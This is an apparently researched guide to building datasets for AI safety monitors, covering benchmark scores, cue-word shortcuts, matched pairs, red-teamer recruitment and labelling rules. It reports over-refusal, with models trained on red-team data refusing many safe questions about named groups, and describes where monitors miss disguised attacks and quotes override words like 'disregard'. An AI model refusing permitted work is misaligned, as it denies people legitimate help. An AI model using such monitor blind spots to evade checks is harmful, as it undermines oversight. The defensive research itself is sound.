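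Of the six older sources, ConvAbuse was the most like the test data and gave the best result, better than all six combined. The ToxiGen version had high jailbreak recall, but about 80% of what it flagged was non-toxic. ToxicChat's lead is also somewhat inflated, because its training and test halves share labelling rules as well as style. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from that of a different definition of "toxic".

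Newer guard models do better, but ToxicChat is still hard for them. In the Qwen team's tests, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.51 on ToxicChat and 0.97 on HarmBench, while WildGuard had 0.71 and 0.99. The largest Qwen3Guard model reached 0.83 on ToxicChat when borderline prompts were counted as safe, but only 0.69 when they were counted as unsafe, so part of the difficulty comes from differences in what each policy treats as unsafe. HarmBench also has no safe prompts, so false alarms cannot lower the score. But the ranking of the models changes between the datasets too. The largest ShieldGemma model beat WildGuard on ToxicChat, with 0.73, but had only 0.57 on HarmBench, which makes HarmBench scores a poor basis for choosing a guard model for real chatbot traffic.

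### Cue words

A cue word is an openly alarming word or phrase that makes a prompt easy to recognise as harmful. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) looked for cue words in HarmBench and a similar, older dataset, AdvBench. Many later datasets have borrowed from both. Golchin and Wetter pooled the 720 prompts, removed function words and common instruction words such as "write" and "create", and picked out the 40 most frequent single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases.

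Alarming language dominated all three lists. Some of it, such as "steal" or "commit identity theft", is alarming in any context. Other phrases become alarming only in a harmful request. For example, "without getting caught" was among the most frequent phrases, although each of its words is neutral. Golchin and Wetter also found that the measured safety of language models depends heavily on these cue words.

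The word lists are limited evidence. They rank phrases without giving the share of prompts that contain them, and AdvBench's many near-duplicates push repeated phrases up the ranking. Golchin and Wetter hold that even unskilled attackers rarely write so openly, but the word analysis depends on this assumption and cannot show that it is true, because there is no matching list from real attacks.

ToxicChat offers some evidence against the claim. Lin and colleagues separately labeled prompts that try to trick the chatbot with seemingly harmless text. These made up 1.75% of the dataset and about a quarter of the toxic prompts, so most toxic prompts had no such disguise. The copied jailbreaks in *WildChat* also suggest that many users who attempt a disguise reuse a well-known one instead of writing their own.

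Other results from ToxicChat suggest the opposite. Perspective and OpenAI's service missed most of the toxic prompts, so few of these can have contained the language such detectors pick up. But a prompt can be blunt without being abusive. A detector trained on hostile comments may well miss a plain request for a sexual story, because the request needs no insults or threats.

Logs can't settle the question, because annotators label a request "safe" if it hides its purpose well enough, so a quarter is a minimum. Most people who tried a free demo in 2023 were also probably not serious criminals. The premise looks too strong as a claim about everyone who sends harmful requests, but it may still hold for skilled attackers, who have the most reason to avoid alarming words and can do the most damage. A dataset should therefore include unsafe prompts both with and without cue words, and the builder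 should report recall separately for each.

### The safe half of the dataset

Whether a monitor learns to use a word as a shortcut depends on the safe examples as much as on the unsafe ones. Suppose a dataset contains 60 unsafe prompts with the word "overdose", and all its safe prompts are office emails and trivia questions without the word. A monitor can then learn to flag the word itself. If the builder adds 140 safe prompts with the same word, from nurses, novelists and worried parents, only 30% of the prompts containing "overdose" are unsafe, and the monitor has to use the rest of the prompt to tell safe from unsafe.

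In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes without such examples, using only harmful prompts and general safe ones (everyday instructions or factual questions). The probes were more than 98% accurate on test data from the same sources. But a Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was also more than 95% accurate on most of the same pairs of datasets.

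The probes then missed most harmful requests from new sources. Wang and colleagues trained them on everyday instructions plus one harmful dataset and tested them on two others. Across seven language models, the probes caught 0% to 31% of the requests in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench.

To find out what the probes had learned, the team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless but keep the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts, but at most 17% after GPT-4o rephrased them in a different style. The probes had evidently learned the sentence pattern typical of the harmful datasets. They had also learned alarming words, since they flagged 40% to 80% of a set of safe questions such as how to "kill" a Python process.

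These were simple probes, each trained on one safe and one harmful dataset, so the figures probably overstate the problem for a production monitor trained on a broader mix. In both cases, the way to avoid the problem is to use safe prompts that cover the same subjects as the unsafe ones and resemble them in length, format and style.

### Hard negatives and matched pairs

The nurses' questions about overdoses are hard negatives, meaning they are safe but look unsafe. A matched pair consists of a safe and an unsafe example that are almost identical except for the part that decides the label. The words and sentence structure they share cannot predict which one is unsafe.

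Along with its keyword prompts, the Qwen team generated pairs of this kind, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". This pair prevents the monitor from treating "how to make" as a sign of harm, but "bomb" still appears only in the unsafe prompt. The dataset therefore also needs safe prompts that contain "bomb", such as questions about bath bombs or wartime bomb disposal, and unsafe prompts about explosives without the word.

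In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tried to balance individual words across a whole dataset. They took harmful requests from 31 public sources and had the language model Claude rewrite each one the way a real person would type it. A filter rejected any harmful version that contained a listed cue word, such as "hack", "scam" or "steal". Claude also wrote a harmless version of each request, keeping as many of the words as possible. In one pair, the harmful request is about which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless one is about which makes passable stage money.

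Even with these rules, new words began to appear mostly in the harmful versions or mostly in the harmless ones. A program therefore kept a running count, for each word, of the pairs that had it only in the harmful version and the pairs that had it only in the harmless version. Once the two counts differed by 30, the program listed the word so that Claude would use it in later pairs in the version where it was less common. By the end, among more than 500,000 pairs, those with "never" only in the harmful version still outnumbered those with it only in the harmless version by 13,896. Further editing reduced the difference to 7,377.

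Rewriting can also change how harmful a request is. An automatic check flagged the labels of 5% of the pairs as possibly wrong, mostly because the harmful version seemed too mild or unclear. Builders who generate matched pairs should reread both versions in a sample of pairs, because mislabeled pairs teach the monitor the wrong distinction.

Researchers can also make matched pairs from images. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) started with unsafe images from an existing dataset and used an image-editing model to remove only the unsafe part, such as a weapon or an insulting gesture. A second model then answered yes-or-no questions about each edited image to check that only the unsafe part had changed. This check rejected 72% of the edits, and people rejected 23% of the rest. The final set has 1,510 pairs.

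Eight general models that accept images and text were 0.2 to 5 percentage points less accurate on the pairs than on the original dataset, with an average drop of about 3 points. Their most common mistake was to label both images in a pair as safe.

Helbling and colleagues also trained small classifiers with 2 to 32 images per class, with and without edited safe versions of the unsafe images. The classifiers trained with the edited versions had higher F1 and AUC on unseen images from the original dataset. Some of that gain may come from having more training images, and the experiment doesn't show whether the gain would persist in a dataset of thousands.

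Shire and Kim directly measured the gain from hard negatives for text. They wrote safe prompts full of security language, such as questions about how attacks work, and added 419 of them to the training data. They then tested the detector on two sets of safe prompts it had not seen. They wrote one set themselves in a similar style and took the other from public collections of conversations and instructions, filtered for security-related topics.

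| Safe test prompts | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |

The hard negatives almost eliminated false alarms on similar prompts but made no real difference on the other prompts. A second detector showed the same pattern, with its false alarm rate falling from 48% to 1% on the similar prompts and from 46% to 39% on the others. Varying the number of hard negatives from 100 to 419 had no clear effect on the other prompts.

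Sentence structure explains some of the remaining false alarms. The first detector flagged 59% of the prompts from public collections that contained a construction such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", compared with 25% of the other prompts from those collections. Many real users write this way for harmless reasons, so the safe examples should include such prompts. Shire and Kim did not test hard negatives taken from the public collections. Until someone does, it is sensible to collect at least some hard negatives from real users, for instance from an earlier monitor's false alarms, and to test on safe prompts from a source not used in training.

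### A check with words alone

A builder can measure how well a prompt's words alone predict its label by training a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words the prompt contains and how often. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a common version. It turns each prompt into a list of word counts and scales down the counts of words that occur in most prompts (a method called TF-IDF). A logistic regression then learns one weight per word and predicts the label from the weighted sum.

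The following Python code uses the free scikit-learn library and runs on an ordinary laptop.

```python
from sklearn.feature_extraction.text import TfidfVectorizer
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.model_selection import GroupKFold, cross_val_score
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline

# texts:  the prompts
# labels: 1 for unsafe, 0 for safe
# groups: the template, conversation or pair each prompt belongs to
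model = make_pipeline(
    TfidfVectorizer(ngram_range=(1, 2), min_df=2),
    LogisticRegression(max_iter=1000))
auc = cross_val_score(model, texts, labels, groups=groups,
                      cv=GroupKFold(5), scoring="roc_auc")
print("AUC from words alone:", auc.mean())

model.fit(texts, labels)
words = model[0].get_feature_names_out()
weights = model[1].coef_[0]
for i in weights.argsort()[-40:]:
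    print(words[i], round(weights[i], 2))
```

The code trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats this five times. It groups related prompts so that they stay on the same side of each split, since otherwise the classifier could score well by recognising a template it saw in training.

An AUC near 0.5 means that single words and two-word phrases reveal little about the label. Most public datasets have a much higher AUC. Wu and Wei ran a similar check on 14 of them and got AUCs from 0.70 to 1.00. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreak data. If a bag-of-words classifier gets 0.95 and an expensive monitor gets 0.97 on the same test, the test is weak evidence that the monitor detects anything beyond vocabulary.

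A high AUC doesn't prove that the monitor relies on the same words, and some harms do have a distinctive vocabulary. Testing on an outside dataset helps show how far that vocabulary carries over. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Polish, compares a bag-of-words model with a fine-tuned language model. Averaged over the harm categories, they scored 0.87 and 0.91 on data from the original sources, and 0.46 and 0.50 on an outside dataset. The language model kept its small lead, but both models lost nearly half of their score.

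A low AUC doesn't guarantee that the prompts are free of surface cues either. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes the method as giving a lower bound on what wording reveals. The method also ignores most sentence structure, which the probes of Wang and colleagues had learned to use. The check is worth repeating with prompt length as the only input, and again with short character sequences, which can pick up differences in punctuation and spelling.

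Builders can use the words a detector weights most heavily to decide which prompts to collect next. When Shire and Kim inspected the weights of their bag-of-words detector, the words that counted most towards classifying a prompt as an attack included "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden". Words about overriding instructions also appeared in 23% of their safe prompts from public collections. If a harmless user might type one of the heavily weighted words, the dataset needs more safe prompts that contain it and more unsafe prompts that do not.

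The same classifier can also identify unsafe test prompts whose wording does not show that they are unsafe. The builder scores each test prompt with a version of the classifier that was not trained on it, then reports the monitor's recall separately for the unsafe prompts with low scores.

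## Recruiting and instructing red teamers

Developers often collect new harmful prompts by paying red teamers to attack a model and saving the transcripts. A harm enters such a dataset only if a red teamer thinks of it, is willing to type it and finds it worth the time. Recruitment, pay and instructions affect all three, so they help determine which harms the dataset includes.

### Who does the attacking

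*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in unusual detail. The researchers recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest through the freelance site Upwork. They made 38,961 attacks on language models of several sizes. Meta later took the prompts for Llama Guard from this collection.

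About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much more skilled than others. Ganguli and colleagues repeated their comparison of language models, adjusting for both differences, and the main results held. The concentration of attacks is a bigger problem for a monitor trained on them, because it can learn the favourite subjects and phrases of 50 people as if they were signs of harm.

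Little is known about who these people were. Only 115 of the 324 answered a demographic survey. Of those, 94 described themselves as white and one as Hispanic or Latino. Seventy-four had a college degree, and none was under 25. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not connect anyone's background to the attacks they wrote. It is also unclear how many of the 50 most active workers answered.

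Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which Ganguli and colleagues estimate came to at least California's minimum wage at the time. Paying per set rewards speed, and some workers sent the same sentence repeatedly with a word or two changed, which produced many attacks but little variety. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind later paid people for their time in *STAR* so that nobody had a reason to rush. Neither team compared payment methods on the same work, so the size of the effect is unknown. A builder who pays per prompt should at least check for repeated templates before accepting the work.

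Protecting red teamers can also change what they produce. Ganguli and colleagues warned workers about upsetting content and encouraged them to choose subjects they could handle. The workers mostly enjoyed the task and reported few negative emotions. But people who can avoid distressing subjects probably will, and child abuse and self-harm were among the less common subjects in the data. The exercise does not show how much of this was due to avoidance.

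One option is to ask for volunteers for the hardest categories and give them more support. Ganguli and colleagues gave the people who reviewed finished conversations a preview of each text, a way to skip it and a shared chat group with the research staff. The same measures would suit red teamers who work on severe harms.

### What people do with an open instruction

Anthropic instructed workers to "make the AI behave badly" and get it to say offensive or harmful things. It suggested a few topics, such as the model's opinions of other cultures or help with robbing a bank, and encouraged workers to invent their own. Ganguli and colleagues chose not to define "harmful" because they considered the concept complex and subjective.

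Reviewers later tagged a random sample of 1,000 attacks with up to two of 20 topics each. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were less common. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful computer code, although the models' training data included code. They suggest that experts might have tried this. They also suggest that the instructions could have mentioned it, but they had kept them loose to encourage creativity. In their own informal testing, the researchers also found successful kinds of attack that are missing from the dataset.

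Open instructions have an advantage too, because they let workers find harms outside a list of topics. Reviewers often had to tag attacks as "Other", and a team that assigned only the listed topics might never have collected them. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with some people working from a list and others exploring freely.

An open instruction also leaves each worker to decide how serious a "harmful" prompt should be. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. For its "harmless" portion, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies, again without a definition of harm. Some asked about violent crimes, while others asked what the model would write in alphabet soup. The dataset has no severity labels to separate the two. If a builder marks every red-team prompt as unsafe, the monitor learns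 to flag harmless prompts like the soup question.

The audit points to another trap. Workers saw two replies from the model and picked the more harmful one, so the other reply was only the less harmful of the pair. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of these preferred replies and sorted them into three groups:

- 12% were acceptable, because the model refused or explained the problem.
- 44% were unhelpful, for example because the model had not understood the question.
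- 44% were harmful.

A builder who treats "preferred" as "safe" would therefore mislabel many harmful replies. The percentages are approximate. When the auditors had 400 items sorted twice, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement, although the size of each group barely changed.

These habits can pass from one dataset to the next. Chehbouni and colleagues note that BeaverTails was built from Anthropic's red-team data. A builder who combines several public datasets may therefore draw on fewer independent groups of red teamers than the number of datasets suggests.

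### Assigning the topics

Weidinger and colleagues tried to control coverage by having a program write each red teamer's instructions. The program filled a template with random values for up to five parameters:

- the rule in the safety policy that the red teamer should get the model to break
- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high)
- the kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information or entertainment
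- a specific topic, which the red teamer chose freely but had to fix before starting
- for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target, defined by gender, race or both

In the 8,360 conversations by 225 red teamers, the instructions spread the attacks fairly evenly across the demographic groups. The exceptions were non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the team could not recruit enough participants from these groups.

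Random assignment also revealed that neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference to how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes, but combinations of the two did (p = 0.004 for hate speech and 0.016 for stereotypes). The model did worse on some groups of non-white women. A looser exercise could easily have missed this pattern, and a dataset with prompts about women and prompts about each race, but few about both together, would contain little evidence of it.

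A red-teaming exercise can cover its chosen harms evenly and still miss others. Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of up to 4,000 conversations from four sources: their own exercise, Anthropic's, a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and chats that users of an AI system had flagged for undesired behaviour. They grouped the conversations by meaning into 20 themes. For seven of these themes, the table gives the share of each source's conversations, calculated from the published counts.

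| Theme | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Creative writing and sexual content | 16% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Gender and race bias, mainly about women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Racism | 2% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | under 1% | 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
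| Image analysis and software | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |

STAR's three largest themes account for 56% of its conversations, compared with 52% for Anthropic and 43% for DEF CON, so by this measure its conversations were no more varied than the others. But STAR's common themes match what its instructions asked for, whereas the looser instructions at Anthropic and DEF CON led people to cluster around subjects the organisers had not singled out. The four sources also differ in their models, participants and dates, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the instructions.

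The last column should worry anyone who relies on red teaming alone. Advice and software themes make up 44% of the chats that real users flagged, but no more than about 1% of any red-team sample. Red teamers' choice of subjects does not explain the whole gap. Users may flag useless answers as well as harmful ones, STAR's red teamers could not upload files, and the grouping may also reflect differences in writing style. Still, a builder who has user complaints should check which subjects are missing from the red-team data and assign them to red teamers.

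Assigning topics has drawbacks. Weidinger and colleagues used at most five parameters because people can only keep so many requirements in mind. They also expect that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under tight instructions, and suggest giving specialists the parameters as starting points. A sensible approach is to assign topics for most of the budget, leave the rest open, and add whatever red teamers find in the open part to the next round of assignments.

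### Matching people to the harm

Weidinger and colleagues expected people to know the stereotypes about their own group better than outsiders do. To test this, they had members of the targeted group carry out half of the attacks on each group and outsiders the other half. Members' and outsiders' success rates did not differ significantly, but these rates do not measure whether members used different or subtler stereotypes, which would matter for a training set.

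Matching had a clearer effect on the people who labelled the conversations. Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders (p < 0.01). For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). The paper's combined figure for outsiders is unreliable because it is given as 30% in the text and 39% in a table, and neither is consistent with 41% on each rule separately.

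The two groups of annotators also noticed different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's hateful remark. The choice of annotators therefore affects which conversations count as unsafe, as well as how many. If a builder can do only some matching, these results favour matching the annotators for hate speech.

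The same reasoning applies to professional knowledge. Weidinger and colleagues gave medical conversations to medical professionals and conversations about public affairs to fact-checkers. In the Anthropic exercise, some workers asked for instructions on making weapons or drugs, and the researchers did not know whether those workers could tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one. An expert should therefore check the replies, even if a general crowd can write the requests.

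### Changing only the instructions

Comparing finished exercises cannot show what the instructions themselves contribute, because so much else differs. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tried to isolate it. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 that used people and 190 that used automated attackers, and identified thirteen dimensions on which the instructions vary:

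- **The request:** how specific the subject is, the length of the text, any examples, and any definitions of harm.
- **The attackers and their target:** the expertise required, the system under attack and how to reach it, what attackers may and may not do, and whether they also judge the results.
- **The running of the exercise:** how to measure success, the format of reports, limits on time or number of attempts, whether people work at the same time, and the incentives.

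Instructions to red teamers range from a single line to more than 500 words, and sessions last from 30 minutes to two weeks. One study paid participants $38, while another paid security professionals $2,000 for ten hours. Two exercises that test the same system for the same harm may have almost nothing else in common.

For their experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions for human red teamers, including Anthropic's. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in total. For psychological harm, the broadest version named only "psychological harm", the middle one named self-harm, and the narrowest added one specific request about self-harm.

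A language model then acted as the red teamer and wrote 100 attacks for each instruction set. The researchers refined these attacks against each of five open models with a standard automated procedure. This produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave a usable result. Another language model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded | Kind of evidence |
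|---|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% | Set by the researchers |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | Observed |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% | Observed |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% | Observed |

All four differences were statistically significant, but their interpretation depends on the last column. Feffer and colleagues chose the harm and the level of detail, and combined every choice with every template. This is a full factorial design and not random assignment, but it also rules out differences between the templates as an explanation for the result. They did not vary length, examples or definitions in this way. They measured length after the rewriting, and the examples and definitions came with the original templates.

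Having only five templates is a serious limitation. Two contain examples and two contain definitions, so anything else that sets those templates apart could account for a difference in success rates. One of the templates without examples came from a study in which security professionals tested computer systems. Its rewritten version asks people to look for exposed files and weak access controls, which is an unusual way to provoke a chatbot. Feffer and colleagues use that version to illustrate a medium-length instruction, but its subject may explain a low success rate better than its length or lack of examples.

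The result for level of detail is firmer, but it differs more between kinds of harm than the averages suggest. Narrower instructions reduced success for autonomy (from 19.2% to 15.3%) and for physical harm (from 14.6% to 12.5%). For psychological harm, success fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level, then rose to 22.7% at the narrowest. Narrowing an instruction also changed its subject. Under autonomy, the middle level was copyright infringement and the narrowest was copying a long passage from one particular novel. Each kind of harm was narrowed in only one way, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of detail from the effect of subject.

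Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with an unnamed frontier model. When they attacked that model and analysed its results alone, length no longer had a significant effect (p = 0.33), but the other three features still did. When the frontier model wrote the attacks, level of detail and length remained significant. The evidence is weakest for examples (p = 0.08) and definitions (p = 0.18), which were significant in that test only when the researchers did not adjust for other differences between the templates.

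The researchers also asked how much the choice of harm matters compared with the choice of model to attack. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the analysis estimates how widely the logarithm of the odds varies. The standard deviation was 0.214 between harms and 0.273 between target models. Converted back into odds, a typical shift is

*e*^0.214 ≈ 1.24 for the harm named, and *e*^0.273 ≈ 1.31 for the target model.

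If 17% of attacks succeed at first, multiplying the odds by 1.24 raises the rate to about 20%, and multiplying by 1.31 raises it to about 21%. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of harm is nearly as consequential as the choice of model. That conclusion applies to the five open models they used, which were about equally easy to attack. When they added the much better defended frontier model, the standard deviation between target models rose to 1.742, which multiplies the odds by about 5.7. The estimate for harms is also based on only three kinds of harm.

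The largest uncertainty is whether people would respond the same way, since every attacker in the experiment was a language model. Feffer and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a formal definition of harm may lower success by triggering safety refusals. People haven't been trained to refuse in this way, and a definition might help them understand the task better. This result alone doesn't justify dropping definitions when hiring people, especially since the Helpful and Harmless audit shows what can happen without them. Builders can instead run a small trial that randomly assigns people one of two versions of the instructions.

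### From the attacks to the monitor

These studies all measure what red teamers elicit from a language model. None trains monitors on data from differently recruited or instructed teams and then measures what each monitor misses. A monitor would plausibly miss the kinds of attack that its training data lacks, but these results do not establish how large the effect is.

The closest evidence comes from Chehbouni and colleagues. In the data they had audited, words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in the red-team portion, while "old" and "young" were more frequent in the ordinary, helpful portion. They trained three small, older models on the helpful portion alone, on the full dataset, and on a filtered version without any prompt that contained one of 50 such identity terms. They then measured how often each model refused safe questions.

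| Model | Helpful portion only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 34% | 23% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26% | 21% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16% | 17% |

On another set of safe questions, each naming a group, the GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the questions about African Americans but only 30% of those about young people. The refusal rates broadly follow which groups the red teamers had written about. This looks like the shortcut a monitor learns from an unbalanced dataset, except that the cue is the name of a group.

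The filtering experiment only partly supports the explanation. Filtering made no real difference to Pythia, and the filtered GPT-2 also refused fewer unsafe questions (49% instead of 61%), so some of the improvement may come from the model refusing less often in general. The experiment also concerns unnecessary refusals, which resemble a monitor's false alarms, so it provides little evidence about missed harms.

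Success rates, the main outcome in Feffer and colleagues' work, are also an imperfect guide for someone building a dataset. A monitor that reads users' prompts should flag a request for a weapon whether or not the model complied, so failed attacks are useful training examples too. Only a monitor that reads replies needs examples in which the model produced something harmful. An instruction with a high success rate may also yield mostly versions of the same request.

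A builder can test directly how red teamers' instructions affect which harms a monitor detects. Suppose red teamers are randomly split into two teams, one working from open instructions and the other from assigned topics. The builder takes the same number of prompts from each team, labels them under the same rules, and trains one monitor on each set. The builder then tests each monitor on unseen prompts from both teams. The invented figures below show one possible outcome.

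| Training data | Recall on open-instruction prompts | Recall on assigned-topic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Open instructions | 92% | 61% |
| Assigned topics | 85% | 90% |

Here the assigned topics would be the better basis for a monitor, since a monitor trained on them loses 7 points on the other team's prompts, while one trained on the open set loses 29. Testing on a third set, such as complaints from real users, would show whether either approach is good enough. The false positive rates need the same comparison.

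Builders who already have a dataset can run an easier version if they know who wrote each prompt. They hold out all the prompts from a few prolific red teamers, train the monitor on the rest, and test it on the held-out prompts. If recall is much lower than on a random test set, the monitor has probably learned some habits of the people who wrote its training prompts. Builders can also run the word check described earlier, treating each red teamer's prompts as one group.

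### What to record

These checks are possible only if the builder keeps the right records from the start. Each red teamer needs a code that replaces their name and is attached to every prompt they write. The builder should use that code to record how the person was recruited, their relevant expertise and languages, the hours they worked, and how much they earned and on what basis. Demographic questions should be voluntary, with the answers stored separately but linked to the code. Anthropic's survey was anonymous, so its answers could not be linked in this way.

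The builder should save and number each version of the instructions, with the exact wording of any examples, definitions and warnings. Changing the instructions during the project can alter the mix of harms without anyone noticing. For every prompt, the builder should record the version number, the harm assigned to the red teamer, the model under attack and whether the attack worked. It also helps to ask red teamers for a sentence about their aim before each attempt, as Ganguli and colleagues did, and to add a severity rating afterwards.

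Each person's share of the data deserves its own figure in the report. If *s*ᵢ is the share of prompts written by person *i*, the effective number of contributors is

1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²).

The effective number of contributors is one divided by the sum of their squared shares of the prompts. It equals the actual number of people when everyone writes the same amount, and falls as a few people dominate. In the Anthropic exercise, 50 people wrote about 80% of the attacks and the other 274 wrote the rest. Even if the work was evenly divided within each group, the effective number is only about 77. The builder should also calculate it for each harm category, because two or three people may have written most of the self-harm prompts in a dataset with hundreds of contributors. Limiting how many prompts one person can submit in a category prevents this and costs less than collecting new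 data later.

Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the red teamers' instructions alongside the results. If the exact wording could help an attacker, they suggest describing the instructions along their thirteen dimensions instead, so that readers can still see which harms the red teamers were told to look for.

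## Writing the labelling rules

Annotators need rules for deciding which prompts are unsafe. Suppose a user asks how burglars pick locks and the assistant refuses to answer. One guideline might count the exchange as unsafe because the question is about crime, while another might count it as safe because the user got no help. Both are reasonable, but a monitor trained under one will score poorly on a test that follows the other.

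### Which part of the exchange to label

Annotators can label the prompt, the response or the whole exchange. *WildGuard* (2024) presents a guard model that detects harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals as three separate tasks. The lock-picking exchange might then have an unsafe prompt, a safe response and a refusal. Separate labels are usually worth the extra work, because the builder can combine them later under any rule but can't recover them from a single label.

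Labelling rules often set different standards for prompts and responses. Under the policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a prompt is unsafe if it raises a potentially harmful topic or tries to get an unsafe answer, but a response is unsafe only if it delivers harmful information or advice. In *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Google's annotators judged each response with the prompt in view, because a reply such as "yes, you can mix those two" may be about paint or cleaning products. Annotators sometimes label the wrong part of an exchange, so the labelling form should highlight the part to judge.

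For AI agents, the unit may be a whole run, including every tool call and its result. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on several units. On ATBench, a set of agent runs, a Qwen3Guard model with four billion parameters had an F1 of 8%, while AgentDoG, a guard model designed for such runs, had 71%. PolicyGuard, which checks whether an agent run breaks a given policy, scored 88% on that task but only 7% on ATBench.

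Pham and colleagues then had a language model rewrite 1,000 safety cases as conversations and agent runs. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3Guard model on the rewrites and the original prompts and responses. Its F1 rose from 10% to 66% on ATBench and barely changed on ordinary prompts and responses. A builder who plans to monitor agents therefore needs labelled runs, but can generate many from existing cases.

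### Harmful topics and usable help

The guideline must also specify whether a harmful topic alone makes a text unsafe, or whether the text must offer usable help. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) places responses on a scale from 0 to 4, with separate descriptions for each of 11 topics. The table summarises the scale for invasion of privacy.

| Level | What the response contains |
|---|---|
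| 0 | A refusal with an explanation |
| 1 | Educational discussion, such as the history or consequences of privacy attacks |
| 2 | Fiction, or general information about how such attacks work |
| 3 | Detailed instructions for getting at personal information, with approval of the act |
| 4 | Steps that someone could plausibly carry out and that might harm a group or public order |

Yin and colleagues define only level 0 as safe, so a lecture on the history of identity theft counts as a low risk of harm. A teaching service might accept level 1, and a company that trains security staff might accept level 2. If a dataset has only two labels and its guideline does not define the boundary between them, each annotator will draw a different one.

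Some labelling policies include exceptions. ShieldGemma's policy allows medical terms and sex education, and exempts violent material with a historical or educational context. Qwen3Guard's definition of violence includes "depictions of violence" and lists no exception for fiction, so an annotator could apply it to a war novel.

Fiction needs its own rule because a story can contain instructions that work. One workable rule is to label a scene in which a character builds a bomb as safe unless a reader could follow the steps to build one. The guideline should give an example of a safe scene and an unsafe one, since annotators will otherwise disagree about how much detail is too much.

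### Two labels or graded severity

Severity levels let each deployer choose which levels to flag without relabelling the data, but they take more work. Only 2,600 of BingoGuard's 54,897 training examples are for learning severity, and their levels come from the models that Yin and colleagues trained to write responses at each level. Experts checked and labelled the 988 test examples.

A monitor's score can't reliably replace severity levels. Yin and colleagues found that the probability a monitor gives to "unsafe" is only weakly related to how severe the response is, and that monitors tend to be overconfident about milder responses. This is to be expected from the training method, since a mild insult that every annotator calls unsafe should score close to 1. Raising the threshold therefore won't reliably limit a monitor to serious harms.

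### Enforcing a policy or inviting opinions

A guideline can tell annotators to apply a written policy or ask for their own views. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach "prescriptive" and the second "descriptive" in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

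| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Asked whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Asked the same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A short definition worked no better than asking annotators for their opinions, so the gain in agreement came from the detailed guidelines. However, agreement doesn't prove that the labels are good, because annotators can consistently apply a bad rule.

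The main argument for inviting annotators' opinions is that the labels show where people differ. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which annotators who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A single policy could hide that pattern. But a representative picture needs dozens or hundreds of annotators for each text, and one study that recruited 641 people covered only 15 texts. Unusual opinions are also hard to tell from mistakes, and taking a majority vote discards the minority views the exercise was meant to collect.

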